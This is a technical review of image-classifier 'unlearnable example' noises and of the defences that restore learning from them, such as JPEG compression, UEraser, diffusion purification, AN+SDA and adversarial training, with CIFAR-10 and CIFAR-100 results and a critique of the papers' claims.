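Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) argued in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* that simple compression was enough to counter unlearnable examples. In early 2023, much of the field believed that no practical countermeasure existed. Before training, their method either converts the images to greyscale, compresses them as JPEGs, or reduces the number of brightness levels per colour channel. Across twelve kinds of noise, it restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to an average of 81.73%, 37.97 percentage points higher than the best earlier preprocessing.

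Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with their average. If the publisher's noise changes them by $\delta_R$, $\delta_G$ and $\delta_B$, the grey value changes by $(\delta_R+\delta_G+\delta_B)/3$. Changes of +8 in red and −8 in green therefore cancel out, while a change of +8 in all three colours raises the grey value by 8.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation. Qin and colleagues point out that copying any single colour channel into the other two also works well against error-minimising noise, even though this leaves that channel's noise unchanged. The more likely reason is that the three channels of a photograph vary together, so the differences between them are small and any noise in those differences is easy to detect. Once the image has only one channel, the noise is harder to distinguish from all the variation in brightness.

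JPEG removes a different part of the noise. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 patterns, from flat to very fine. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. At quality 10 out of 100, the standard brightness table uses a step of 80 for the flat pattern and 255 for the finest ones.

Noise of 8/255 can change any of these weights by at most 64, because 64 changes of size 8 form a vector of length $8\sqrt{64}=64$. In most photographs the weights of the finest patterns are close to zero, and JPEG rounds them to zero unless they exceed 127, so it removes fine noise. Brightening a whole block by 8 changes the weight of the flat pattern by the full 64, which alters its rounded value about four times in five, so broad changes in brightness tend to survive. JPEG usually stores colour more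 coarsely than brightness, which may be why it also works against the coloured patches of the synthetic separable noise.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new noise, gives the fullest comparison of the two operations. It tests seven defences on twelve older noises. These are some of its results for a ResNet-18, in percent.

| CIFAR-10 with | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG |
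|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.26 | 89.09 | 78.91 |
| Game-theoretic | 11.71 | 89.52 | 79.34 |
| Synthetic separable | 22.73 | 67.83 | 79.50 |
| RobustEM | 25.81 | 66.16 | 80.99 |
| Autoregressive | 11.68 | 38.87 | 81.33 |
| One-pixel | 25.32 | 27.33 | 80.87 |
| Error-maximising | 31.41 | 20.99 | 81.32 |
| Convolutional | 25.48 | 22.89 | 43.31 |

Greyscale works better than JPEG compression against error-minimising and game-theoretic noise, but it does almost nothing against several other types. JPEG is the better choice for a trainer who doesn't know which noise the publisher used, because it raised accuracy to between 78.91% and 81.58% for eleven of the twelve noises tested. The exception is convolutional noise, because its filters alter both coarse and fine patterns. COIN, a defence that applies random matrix transformations to the images, reached 72.02% accuracy against convolutional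 noise but only 19.49% against error-minimising noise.

The results for JPEG are so similar because the compression causes most of the remaining loss. Cai and colleagues combined JPEG at quality 10 with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. Accuracy was 82.24% when the training data had no noise, about 12 points below ordinary training, and 81.93% when it had class-wise error-minimising noise. Milder compression preserves some clean accuracy but leaves more of the noise. At quality 50, accuracy was 86.09% without noise and 69.07% with it, and at quality 90 it was 87.90% and 25.48%.

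Greyscale conversion appears to reduce accuracy less. A network trained on greyscale images with game-theoretic noise still reached 89.52% accuracy, so the loss of colour itself probably lowers accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

The 81.73% average may come from picking the best operation for each noise, as comparisons in later papers often do. If so, a trainer may not be able to count on reaching it, because choosing the best operation requires either clean labelled images or knowledge of the noise.

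### UEraser

Qin and colleagues thought that augmentation had failed because it was too mild. Their method, UEraser, uses more aggressive augmentations and picks out those that the network finds hardest. Written as a formula, it is close to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T\in A}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with the publisher's noise, and $A$ is a set of augmentations instead of a set of small pixel changes. Each augmentation $T$ combines three operations. PlasmaTransform varies brightness and contrast according to a random cloud-like pattern, TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen operation such as rotation at a random strength, and ChannelShuffle swaps the colour channels. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

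1. Draw $K$ random augmentations for every image. The default is five.
2. Run the network on all $K$ versions and compute the loss of each.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the rest.
4. Average the losses of the kept versions over the batch and update the weights.
5. After a fixed number of passes over the data (50 for CIFAR-10), set $K$ to 1 and continue with ordinary random augmentation.

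Step 3 works against the noise because a version with intact noise is easy to classify and has a low loss. The version with the highest loss is more likely to be one in which the augmentation has disrupted the noise, so the network has to learn from the picture.

These changes far exceed the usual budget of 8/255. If a pixel has a red value of 20 and a blue value of 200, swapping the two channels changes each value by 180/255, more than twenty times that budget. Adversarial training with a budget of that size would be useless, because the perturbation could turn a picture of a cat into one of a truck. An augmentation can make large changes because it leaves the object recognisable. But unlike adversarial training with a large enough budget, UEraser can't cancel the noise exactly, so it relies on making the noise an unreliable guide to the label.

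The table gives the accuracy that Qin and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18. UEraser-Lite uses one random augmentation per image throughout.

| CIFAR-10 with | Ordinary training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.78 | 93.94 | 93.66 |
| Error-minimising | 21.24 | 90.78 | 93.38 |
| RobustEM | 33.12 | 85.49 | 91.02 |
| Synthetic separable | 14.95 | 84.92 | 85.07 |
| Autoregressive | 12.04 | 92.08 | 93.16 |

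The method lowers accuracy on clean data by about one point, much less than JPEG does. With $K$ kept at five for all 300 passes, accuracy with error-minimising noise reaches 95.24%, slightly higher than with ordinary training on clean images for the usual 200 passes.

Most of the gain comes from the augmentations, since selecting the hardest version adds between 0.15 and 5.5 points in the table. On error-minimising noise, PlasmaTransform alone gives 29.48% accuracy and TrivialAugment alone gives 48.81%. Combining TrivialAugment with ChannelShuffle gives 69.24%, and using all three gives 90.78%. With 300 training passes instead of 200, the Lite version reaches 94.19% and the full version 94.83%, so selection matters less with longer training.

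Qin and colleagues say that UEraser needs about as much computation as adversarial training when $K$ equals the number of attack steps, but note that the $K$ versions can run in parallel. It could need less than that, because choosing a version requires only its loss, not its gradient. If computing gradients takes about twice as long as running the network forward, using five versions for 50 of the 200 passes over the data adds roughly a third to the computation. The longer schedule adds more, since ordinary training on CIFAR-10 converges in about 60 passes, while even UEraser-Lite needs more than 150.

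UEraser also worked when the publisher used more noise or anticipated the defence. With a poison budget of 24/255, it reached 84.59% accuracy, compared with 79.31% for adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Qin and colleagues also tested error-minimising noise that the publisher had optimised through UEraser's augmentations. The most effective version, designed against PlasmaTransform and ChannelShuffle, lowered UEraser's accuracy only to 89.07%. Noise designed against all three operations was a poor shortcut even for an undefended network, which reached 44.26% accuracy when trained on it.

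The tests of UEraser included two situations closer to real use. In the first, only the trucks in CIFAR-10 carried noise. An ordinary network classified 40 of 1,000 clean trucks correctly and 674 as cars, while a network trained with UEraser classified 898 correctly. In the second, a pretrained ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on images with error-minimising noise, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy was 66% without a defence and about 95% with UEraser. Enlarging the images without using pretrained weights gave only 34%, so most of the improvement to 66% came from the pretraining.

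Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they retested UEraser. It reached 82.08% against error-minimising noise, but only 43.34% against RobustEM and 45.83% against autoregressive noise, and the last two figures are about half of what Qin and colleagues reported. The training schedule may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues list 80 passes at an initial learning rate of 0.1 as their standard setting, whereas UEraser's default is 200 passes at 0.01. If they used their standard setting for UEraser, they stopped training well before it would normally converge.

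Qin and colleagues may also have mislabelled JPEG results as greyscale in the UEraser paper's comparison with compression. They report 78.05% for greyscale against error-minimising noise, 11 points lower than Wang and colleagues found. Qin and colleagues' greyscale figures for this noise and for RobustEM are within a point of Wang and colleagues' JPEG figures.

### Projection, autoencoders and diffusion models

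Other defences try to isolate the noise and remove it. Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on linear separability, removes whatever a linear classifier finds most useful:

1. Train a linear classifier on the altered images.
2. Take its weight vectors, one for each class, and compute an orthonormal basis for the space they span. Write the basis as the columns of a matrix $Q$.
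3. Replace every image $x$ with $x-QQ^{\top}x$, and train the deep network on the results.

With ten classes, this removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. It should work if each class's noise lies mostly along one direction, because a linear classifier will find that direction. It should fail against autoregressive noise and RobustEM, which a linear classifier mostly fails to pick out of the altered images, and the results support both predictions.

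| CIFAR-10 with | UEraser | Projection | Diffusion (ECLIPSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 82.08 | 64.37 | 82.07 |
| Game-theoretic | 31.28 | 88.33 | 85.60 |
| Synthetic separable | 85.93 | 89.73 | 84.58 |
| RobustEM | 43.34 | 30.18 | 82.05 |
| Autoregressive | 45.83 | 29.45 | 87.16 |
| One-pixel | 46.55 | 88.98 | 61.47 |
| Error-maximising | 66.46 | 46.35 | 86.33 |
| Convolutional | 40.78 | 28.66 | 34.18 |

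(The figures are from Wang and colleagues, again for a ResNet-18. The UEraser results for one-pixel and game-theoretic noise varied by 17 to 18 points between runs.)

D-VAE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A tight limit on the information in the code forces the network to drop details, usually including the publisher's noise. D-VAE also learns a code for each class, and a second part of the network reconstructs the noise from this code so that the trainer can subtract it. In tests by Cai and colleagues, D-VAE raised accuracy to 91.42% for error-minimising noise and 91.77% for autoregressive noise, and lowered accuracy on clean data by little more than a percentage point. Wang and colleagues got only 75.44% for error-minimising noise with the same defence. Cai and colleagues used the class-wise form of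 the noise, which may be easier for class codes to capture.

ECLIPSE, a form of diffusion purification (adding random noise and then reconstructing a plausible picture), exceeds 82% for six of the eight noises in the table. It does badly on convolutional noise, probably because a slightly filtered photograph is already a plausible picture, so reconstruction doesn't undo the filtering. The other exception is one-pixel noise, which makes one large change that a moderate amount of random noise may not hide.

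According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, generative methods restore images well, but their complex networks and need for extra data make them hard to use at large scale. The extra data normally consists of clean images, which the trainer may not have.

### Noise over the whole frequency spectrum

Publishers have responded with noise designed to survive these defences. Two such methods, FUSE (Cai and colleagues) and DUNE (Wang and colleagues), appeared at the same machine learning conference in 2026. The results below for each method come from its designers, and neither group tested the other's noise.

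FUSE starts from the observation that fine patterns carry most of the useful signal in older noises. Cai and colleagues removed the finer half of the frequency range from the training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the filtered images. On CIFAR-100 with transferable noise, filtering raised the network's accuracy from 1.21% to 58.64%, compared with 63.20% for filtered clean images. They call this a collapse of existing methods, which is too strong for CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 reached between 23.56% and 54.16% after filtering with the five older noises, compared with 90.41% for clean images.

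To make noise that doesn't depend on any one part of the spectrum, they train a small generator network, which takes an image and produces noise within 8/255. As in the min-min method, training alternates between the generator and a source model. The generator has three goals:

- **Survive the loss of any band.** Each step removes a random band of frequencies from the altered image. The generator has to keep the source model's loss on the remainder small.
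- **Spread the energy.** If $\hat\delta(u,v)$ is the strength of the noise at frequency $(u,v)$, then $P(u,v)=|\hat\delta(u,v)|^2/\sum|\hat\delta|^2$ is that frequency's share of the total energy. The generator maximises the entropy $-\sum P\log P$, which is largest when all the shares are equal.
- **Tie coarse and fine noise together.** The source model should make the same prediction from the coarse part of an altered image as from the fine part, and the noise should distort both parts to a similar degree.

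The random removal of bands does most of the work. With it, a low-pass filter leaves accuracy at 10.13%, and without it at 57.35%.

Cutout, CutMix and Mixup gave 10.13%, 13.09% and 14.35% against FUSE. D-VAE gave 12.23% and projection 10.50%. A defence by Zhu, Yu and Gao that combines contrastive-learning augmentation with adversarial noise did somewhat better, at 25.07%. Cai and colleagues didn't report results for UEraser or for diffusion purification, although one diffusion purification method, ECLIPSE, is among the more dependable defences against older noise.

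Strong compression still helps the trainer against FUSE. With a low-pass filter and JPEG at quality 10, accuracy reached 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images after the same treatment. Accuracy fell to 35.16% at quality 20 and 25.41% at quality 50. Cai and colleagues say FUSE keeps accuracy near random guessing over a wide range of qualities, but the accuracy they report is within three points of random guessing only at qualities 80 and 90.

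FUSE also had little effect on a large pretrained model. Cai and colleagues took CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, and fine-tuned only the last layers of its image encoder. Fine-tuning on images with FUSE noise still raised CLIP's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set from 79.21% to 86.24%, compared with 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images.

*When Priors Backfire* reports a stronger result for BAIT, the noise aimed at pretrained networks. The noise kept an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 near chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a broad range of JPEG qualities. The two results don't conflict, because this test didn't use CLIP.

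### Pixel noise combined with colour shifts

DUNE combines two kinds of noise that need different defences. One is pixel noise of up to 8/255. For each image, the publisher takes 30 PGD steps towards the class three places further down the list, so images of class 2 move towards class 5. The publisher averages the gradients over five training checkpoints of a pretrained ResNet-18.

The other is a colour shift, which adds the same three numbers to every image of a class, one each for the red, green and blue channels. The publisher finds these numbers with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate shifts towards the best ones found so far and needs no gradients. A uniform shift changes the average of every block, and JPEG mostly preserves these averages. Cropping and mirroring leave the shift unchanged.

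Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 in percent.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise only | 77.50 | 9.82 | 80.65 |
| Colour shifts only | 28.96 | 64.44 | 31.93 |
| Both | 24.41 | 11.85 | 31.18 |

JPEG removes the pixel noise, and greyscale removes much of the colour shift, but after either one the network still has an intact shortcut. Accuracy with DUNE averaged about 25% across the seven defences. Over two networks, DUNE's average was 14.95 to 50.82 percentage points lower than those of the twelve older noises. The abstract gives these differences as percentages, which are easy to mistake for DUNE's accuracy.

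DUNE has an advantage in these comparisons because its colour shifts don't have to stay within 8/255. Wang and colleagues limit them with measures of image quality instead. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, incurs a penalty only below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255 per pixel value. Two measures of visual similarity restrict the shifts further, but the paper doesn't report how large the shifts end up. A comparison at equal budgets would show how much of the robustness comes from combining two kinds of noise and how much from using more noise.

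ECLIPSE was the best of the seven defences against DUNE, with 57.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, UEraser raised accuracy from 6.78% to 49.22%, almost as high as the 49.80% to 53.40% it reached on the four older noises. So on larger images, DUNE offered hardly any more protection against UEraser than the older noises did.

A trainer who knows how DUNE works can also remove its colour shift and then its pixel noise. Normalising each colour channel of an image separately subtracts the channel's average, which removes a uniform shift exactly unless clipping has changed it. JPEG can then remove the pixel noise. Wang and colleagues tried this combination and measured 67.97% accuracy for a ResNet-18, compared with 79% to 82% for the six older noises they included. They also tried adding random colour shifts and random pixel noise during training, but accuracy stayed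 below 30%. Random shifts leave the average colour of a class unchanged, so a network can still learn it.

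## Adding noise from a two-layer network

Zhu, Yu and Gao use a network to locate the noise, whereas compression and most augmentations treat every image the same way regardless of its noise. Their detection test works because a two-layer network can fit almost every poisoned dataset, so they use such a network to compute a second noise that makes the data hard for simple networks to fit. The trainer adds this noise to the images, then trains the real model with strong augmentation. They call the method SDA+AN or AN+SDA, for stronger data augmentations and adversarial noises.

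### How the method works

Here $x_i$ is a training image that already contains the publisher's noise, $h$ is the two-layer network, and $f$ is the deep network the trainer ultimately wants to use.

1. Train $h$ adversarially on the poisoned data. For each batch, PGD finds perturbations of size at most $\eta$ that raise the loss, and $h$ learns from the perturbed images.
2. Hold $h$ fixed and use PGD once more to compute one noise pattern per image:
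$$a_i=\arg\max_{\|a\|\le\eta}\;\ell\big(h(x_i+a),\,y_i\big).$$
3. Replace every $x_i$ with $x_i+a_i$. This noise never changes again.
4. Train $f$ on the new images, drawing a fresh augmentation $T$ each time:
$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i+a_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

The paper describes $\eta$ only as small.

The toy model with two classes and a linear classifier helps explain why this could work. In that model, the publisher's error-minimising noise was $e_p\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$. A classifier trained on the altered images learns weights that match this pattern, so the noise that raises its loss most is $-\eta\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$. Adding it leaves $(e_p-\eta)\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which is zero if the two budgets are equal. A real two-layer network won't match the publisher's noise so exactly, so the trainer can expect to cancel only part of it.

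Zhu, Yu and Gao don't explain why $h$ needs adversarial training first. Without it, the noise would probably exploit quirks of that network and have little effect on a ResNet-18. A network already trained on such noise has to rely on broader patterns, and noise that targets those patterns should transfer better to other networks.

The augmentations in step 4 come from contrastive learning. A random resized crop cuts out part of the image and enlarges it to full size, which changes the scale of the publisher's pattern and blurs its fine detail. The trainer also mirrors images at random, varies their colours (colour jitter) and turns some grey.

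Ordinary adversarial training uses the deep network to search for new perturbations throughout training. Here the search uses only the small network and ends before the deep network starts training. This saves time, but the trainer could poison the data a second time, because a publisher of error-maximising noise also adds fixed adversarial noise to correctly labelled images.

### What each part contributes

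Zhu, Yu and Gao tested the two parts separately and together on CIFAR-10. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images in percent. The last column gives their best result from adversarial training, UEraser or the compression methods of Image Shortcut Squeezing. EntF noise is designed to counter adversarial training, so it does little harm to an undefended network.

| CIFAR-10 with | No defence | Added noise only | Strong augmentation only | Both | Best other defence |
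|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-16 | 19.86 | 56.35 | 77.20 | 93.51 | 85.78 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 10.09 | 10.72 | 75.62 | 88.01 | 86.37 |
| NTGA | 11.23 | 17.96 | 78.48 | 89.00 | 85.64 |
| Transferable | 10.00 | 90.07 | 73.80 | 92.76 | 84.32 |
| RobustEM | 25.30 | 25.69 | 79.21 | 79.28 | 83.84 |
| Autoregressive | 17.18 | 14.57 | 75.81 | 80.20 | 87.21 |
| Error-maximising | 7.19 | 28.74 | 56.96 | 61.19 | 84.75 |
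| EntF | 83.10 | 48.15 | 90.84 | 88.17 | 87.40 |

The full method beats the other three defences on five of the eight noises. The comparison is fairly strict, because for at least five noises the adversarial training figure is the best of several variants. Against error-maximising noise, the method falls short by more than 23 points, which the paper understates by calling it only "a little" suboptimal.

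Strong augmentation accounts for most of the accuracy gain against most of the noises. Against sample-wise error-minimising noise, the added noise raises accuracy by only 0.63 points alone, but by 12.39 points on top of strong augmentation. A deep network can rely on a weak shortcut as long as the shortcut predicts the labels, so cancelling part of the noise may change very little. Cai and colleagues saw this with their FUSE noise, where cutting the budget from 8/255 to 2/255 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 9.41% to 11.00%. Strong augmentation makes a shortcut less reliable, and weakening the noise may then be enough to make the network learn from the image content instead.

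Two noises don't fit this pattern. Against transferable noise, the added noise alone gives 90.07%, more than strong augmentation does, and the paper does not explain why. Against RobustEM, the added noise gains practically nothing with or without augmentation, which is less surprising because the publisher designs RobustEM to survive this kind of noise.

In the EntF row, adding the trainer's noise lowers an undefended network's accuracy from 83.10% to 48.15%. The noise can therefore interfere with learning, although Zhu, Yu and Gao expected a small budget to leave the images' original features intact. Strong augmentation recovers most of the lost accuracy, and the full method ends up less than three points below augmentation alone. A trainer who applies the defence to data that turn out to be clean might see a similar loss.

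### Stronger augmentation, more classes and cost

The contrastive augmentations have an adjustable strength. At strength 0, the trainer uses only resized cropping and mirroring, and at strength 1 it adds the full colour changes. The table gives accuracy without added noise.

| CIFAR-10 with | Strength 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-16 | 46.95 | 59.53 | 69.68 | 74.30 | 77.20 |
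| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 44.69 | 66.77 | 72.63 | 73.22 | 75.62 |
| RobustEM | 63.72 | 72.19 | 78.44 | 80.55 | 79.21 |

Even at strength 0.2, the network does far better than with ordinary cropping and mirroring, which left it at 10.09% accuracy on error-minimising noise. Resized crops may account for much of this gain, but the experiment has no run at strength 0 to separate their effect from that of mild colour changes. Most of the remaining gain comes by strength 0.6. Raising the strength further helps most against region noise, perhaps because its blocks of constant colour give the colour changes more to disrupt.

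On CIFAR-100, the added noise matters more:

| CIFAR-100 with | Adversarial training | Added noise only | Strong augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-16 | 53.08 | 24.83 | 44.60 | 72.86 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 52.23 | 5.26 | 49.82 | 71.56 |
| RobustEM | 49.85 | 7.12 | 50.61 | 49.40 |

For the first two noises, the full method comes within about five points of the 76.27% that Cai and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-100. On RobustEM, it is half a point behind adversarial training, although Zhu, Yu and Gao say their defence beats adversarial training on all three noises. The added noise also makes the RobustEM result slightly worse than augmentation alone.

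On one graphics card, AN+SDA took about 80 minutes on either dataset, while adversarial training took about 270 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 480 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training took longer on CIFAR-100 because it made 200 passes over the data, compared with 110 for CIFAR-10. The deep network in AN+SDA made 200 passes in both cases, so adversarial training took about six times as long per pass on either dataset.

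Most of the adversarial training time in this comparison comes from the ten PGD steps per batch. A single-step version needs roughly two gradient computations per update instead of eleven. Scaling the measured times accordingly gives about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10, less than AN+SDA takes. By this estimate, AN+SDA is faster than the ten-step version but not the single-step one, so any advantage over single-step adversarial training would have to be in accuracy.

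### Is undetectable noise harmless?

Zhu, Yu and Gao didn't arrive at this method by trial and error. They had an argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The publisher's noise does its damage because simple networks can fit it.
2. If simple networks can no longer fit a dataset, it therefore no longer misleads a deep network.
3. So a trainer who makes the noise undetectable to simple networks restores learning.

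Zhu, Yu and Gao state the first premise in the conference version of the paper, where they write that properties simple networks can fit "are the reason why unlearnable examples work". The second premise turns this explanation into a defence. If the argument were sound, the trainer could process the data, rerun the two-layer test and know from a low score that training was safe.

They tested the argument in follow-up experiments on error-maximising noise, where the defence had done worst. Besides the usual added noise, which raises the two-layer network's loss, they tried noise that lowers it, which they generated by running PGD in the opposite direction and called anti-adversarial noise. They then measured how well simple networks could fit the resulting data and how well a ResNet-18 trained on it classified clean images.

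| Noise added to error-maximising data | Linear test | Two-layer test | Accuracy, ordinary augmentation | Accuracy, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.48 | 98.52 | 14.23 | 56.96 |
| Loss-raising | 32.53 | 37.81 | 28.74 | 61.19 |
| Loss-lowering | 90.40 | 97.33 | 63.99 | 74.36 |

(The paper labels the two test columns as the two-layer test and the downward brightness shift. However, a longer table of detection results in the paper's appendix gives 80.48% and 98.52% as the linear and two-layer scores for this noise, and 99.96% for the shift, so the labels are probably wrong. The scores fall on the same side of the 70% threshold under either reading. The undefended accuracy of 14.23% also differs from the 7.19% given earlier, probably because the ablation used 200 passes and the earlier run 100.)

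With the loss-raising noise, both scores fall far below the threshold, as its designers intended, and even below clean CIFAR-10's 46.53% and 57.33%. A trainer who relied on the tests would call this dataset clean, but a ResNet-18 trained on it with ordinary augmentation reaches only 28.74%. The second premise is false as stated, because a dataset that simple networks cannot fit can still mislead a deep one.

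It isn't clear whether the remaining harm comes from the publisher's noise or the trainer's, though the EntF result makes the trainer's noise a plausible cause. The source doesn't affect the argument, since the second premise is about any dataset that simple networks fail to fit. It might matter to a trainer, because a smaller $\eta$ could help if the trainer's noise is the cause.

The loss-lowering noise reverses the outcome. Both simple networks still fit the data easily, scoring above 90%, but the ResNet-18 reaches 63.99% with ordinary augmentation and 74.36% with strong augmentation. This counts against the first premise. If a simple network's ability to fit the data ruined training, the last row of the table should be about as bad as the first. The result is odder still because the trainer has, in effect, added error-minimising noise made with a two-layer source model, and this has helped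 the deep network learn more from the images.

Zhu, Yu and Gao suggest that the direction of the noise explains the difference. A publisher who raises the loss moves each image away from its class. A trainer who also raises the loss may push it further away, while one who lowers the loss may push it back. This explanation requires the adversarially trained two-layer network to rely largely on the picture, which is plausible but untested. If it is correct, whether a trainer should raise or lower the loss depends on the publisher's noise. The detection tests don't identify the kind of noise, so a trainer would need some clean labelled images to choose. Even with the better choice, accuracy stays about ten points below that of adversarial training.

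These are single results on one type of noise, and the paper doesn't report detection scores after adding noise to the other types. But the argument also has a problem with error-minimising noise, where added noise alone left accuracy at 10.72%. Either the data were still detectable and the added noise failed at its purpose, or they had become undetectable and remained just as harmful.

Strong augmentation gives another check, because it hides the noise from the two-layer network without any added noise:

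| CIFAR-10 with | Two-layer test, ordinary augmentation | Two-layer test, strong augmentation | ResNet-18 accuracy, strong augmentation | ResNet-18 accuracy, added noise as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 57.33 | 27.41 | – | – |
| Region-16 | 99.98 | 35.20 | 77.20 | 93.51 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.77 | 27.28 | 75.62 | 88.01 |
| RobustEM | 99.41 | 27.27 | 79.21 | 79.28 |

Under strong augmentation, the two-layer network fits error-minimising data no better than clean data, so adding noise cannot make the data any less detectable. It still raises the ResNet-18's accuracy by 12 points. On CIFAR-100, the two-layer network scores 11.25% on error-minimising data and 10.67% on clean data, and the added noise raises accuracy by 22 points. Something that the two-layer network could not detect must have been lowering the deep network's accuracy. The added noise does not improve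 training in general, since it lowered accuracy on EntF. Region noise is still the easiest of the three to detect, yet accuracy with augmentation alone is higher on it than on error-minimising noise.

The scores may also be low because a two-layer network learns too little under strong augmentation. It struggles even with clean photographs, and a network that fits barely a quarter of its training data would miss many shortcuts that a ResNet-18 can learn.

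Zhu, Miao and colleagues later raised doubts about linear shortcuts, but a two-layer network may still capture what matters, since it can fit the error-maximising and autoregressive images that a linear classifier fits less well. The experiment with loss-lowering noise is harder to reconcile with this idea, because the two-layer score hardly changed while accuracy with ordinary augmentation rose by about 50 points.

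A shortcut's detectability and harm are still loosely associated, because augmentations that weaken the shortcut tend to reduce both. However, a low score on the two-layer test after such augmentation is not evidence that the data are safe to train on.

### A test against newer noise

Cai and colleagues included AN+SDA among the defences they tried against FUSE in 2026. They report 88.01% for error-minimising noise, 80.20% for autoregressive noise, 78.83% for one-pixel noise, 64.34% for synthetic separable noise and 25.07% for FUSE.

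Some of these figures are probably not new measurements. The results for error-minimising and autoregressive noise match those of Zhu, Yu and Gao to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely for averages over five new runs. Cai and colleagues also describe their error-minimising noise as class-wise, while the original 88.01% is for sample-wise noise. Their figure for clean data, 92.76%, is identical to the original result for transferable noise. If they copied it from the wrong column, it doesn't show how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images.

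The results for one-pixel, synthetic separable and FUSE noise have no counterpart in the 2023 paper, so they are more likely to be independent tests. The 64.34% for synthetic separable noise is surprisingly low next to the 93.51% for Region-16, since both noises use sixteen 8-by-8-pixel blocks. A two-layer network may cancel region noise more easily because that noise repeats one pattern for a whole class, while the synthetic noise varies from image to image.

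FUSE is also class-wise, so variation between images can't be the main reason it survives. Its designers trained it to work with any band of frequencies missing, which should protect it from the blurring that resized crops cause. Because FUSE still works at a quarter of its usual budget, the added noise would have to cancel nearly all of the perturbation to make much difference.

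## Adversarial training on poisoned data

Standard adversarial training takes longer than the two-layer method, but it has a guarantee that the defences described so far lack. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that adversarial training limits the loss on clean images whenever the trainer's budget is at least as large as the publisher's.

### The guarantee

Write $x'_i=x_i+\delta_i$ for the altered version of a clean image $x_i$, and suppose that $e_a\ge e_p$. The argument takes three steps:

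1. The perturbation $-\delta_i$ has size at most $e_p$, so it is within the trainer's budget. Adding it to $x'_i$ gives back the clean image.
2. The worst perturbation within the budget produces at least as much loss as any other. The loss on the clean image is therefore no higher than the worst loss around the altered one.
3. Averaging over all $n$ images gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le e_a}\ell\big(f(x'_i+a_i),y_i\big).$$

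Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. The inequality holds for any classifier, any loss and any noise within the budget, so the trainer doesn't need to know what the noise looks like.

Tao and colleagues state the result for distributions of images. The average loss on the clean distribution is at most the adversarial risk, which is the average worst-case loss, on the poisoned one. They measure the gap between the distributions with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the smallest $\epsilon$ for which one can turn into the other without any image moving by more than $\epsilon$ or changing its label. This distance is symmetric, so poisoning that moves the distribution by at most $e_p$ leaves the clean distribution within $e_p$ of the poisoned one. By an earlier result that they cite, the highest average loss over all distributions within $e_p$ of the poisoned one equals the adversarial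 risk when each image can be perturbed by up to $e_p$.

If $e_a$ is smaller than $e_p$, a clean image may lie outside the region that adversarial training covers, so the guarantee no longer applies. If $e_a$ is larger, the guarantee still applies, but the bound is looser because the worst case covers more perturbations.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A bound on the clean loss is useful only if the adversarial risk is low. Even without poisoning, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way withstands attacks of 8/255 on only about half of unseen images. With the same adversarial risk on poisoned data, the theorem would guarantee only about 50% accuracy on clean images, far below the roughly 85% that experiments usually find. The theorem also doesn't prevent a publisher from choosing noise that keeps the adversarial risk high.

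PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so the loss measured in training could be lower than the true maximum, and even lower than the loss on the clean images. Tao and colleagues suggest a possible replacement, certified training, which uses a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss.

A large network can also achieve a low adversarial loss on the 50,000 images it was trained on while doing badly on new ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on generalisation and say that analysing it would be useful.

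The trainer can partly check for this by attacking held-out images. If a network classifies 50% of the altered held-out images correctly under every perturbation up to size $e_a\ge e_p$, it must also classify at least 50% of the clean versions correctly, because each clean image is one of those perturbed versions. Ordinary held-out accuracy can't provide this bound, because the network may be relying on the noise. PGD doesn't test every perturbation, so it only estimates the bound, and the trainer still has to assume that the noise is no larger than $e_a$.

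### A model with strong and weak features

To show how the defence works, Tao and colleagues analyse a problem with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature with average $y$ and $d$ weak features with average $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. All features have Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The researchers consider a publisher who may shift each feature by $2\eta$ and uses this budget either to reverse the weak features, making their average $-y\eta$, or to strengthen them, making it $3y\eta$.

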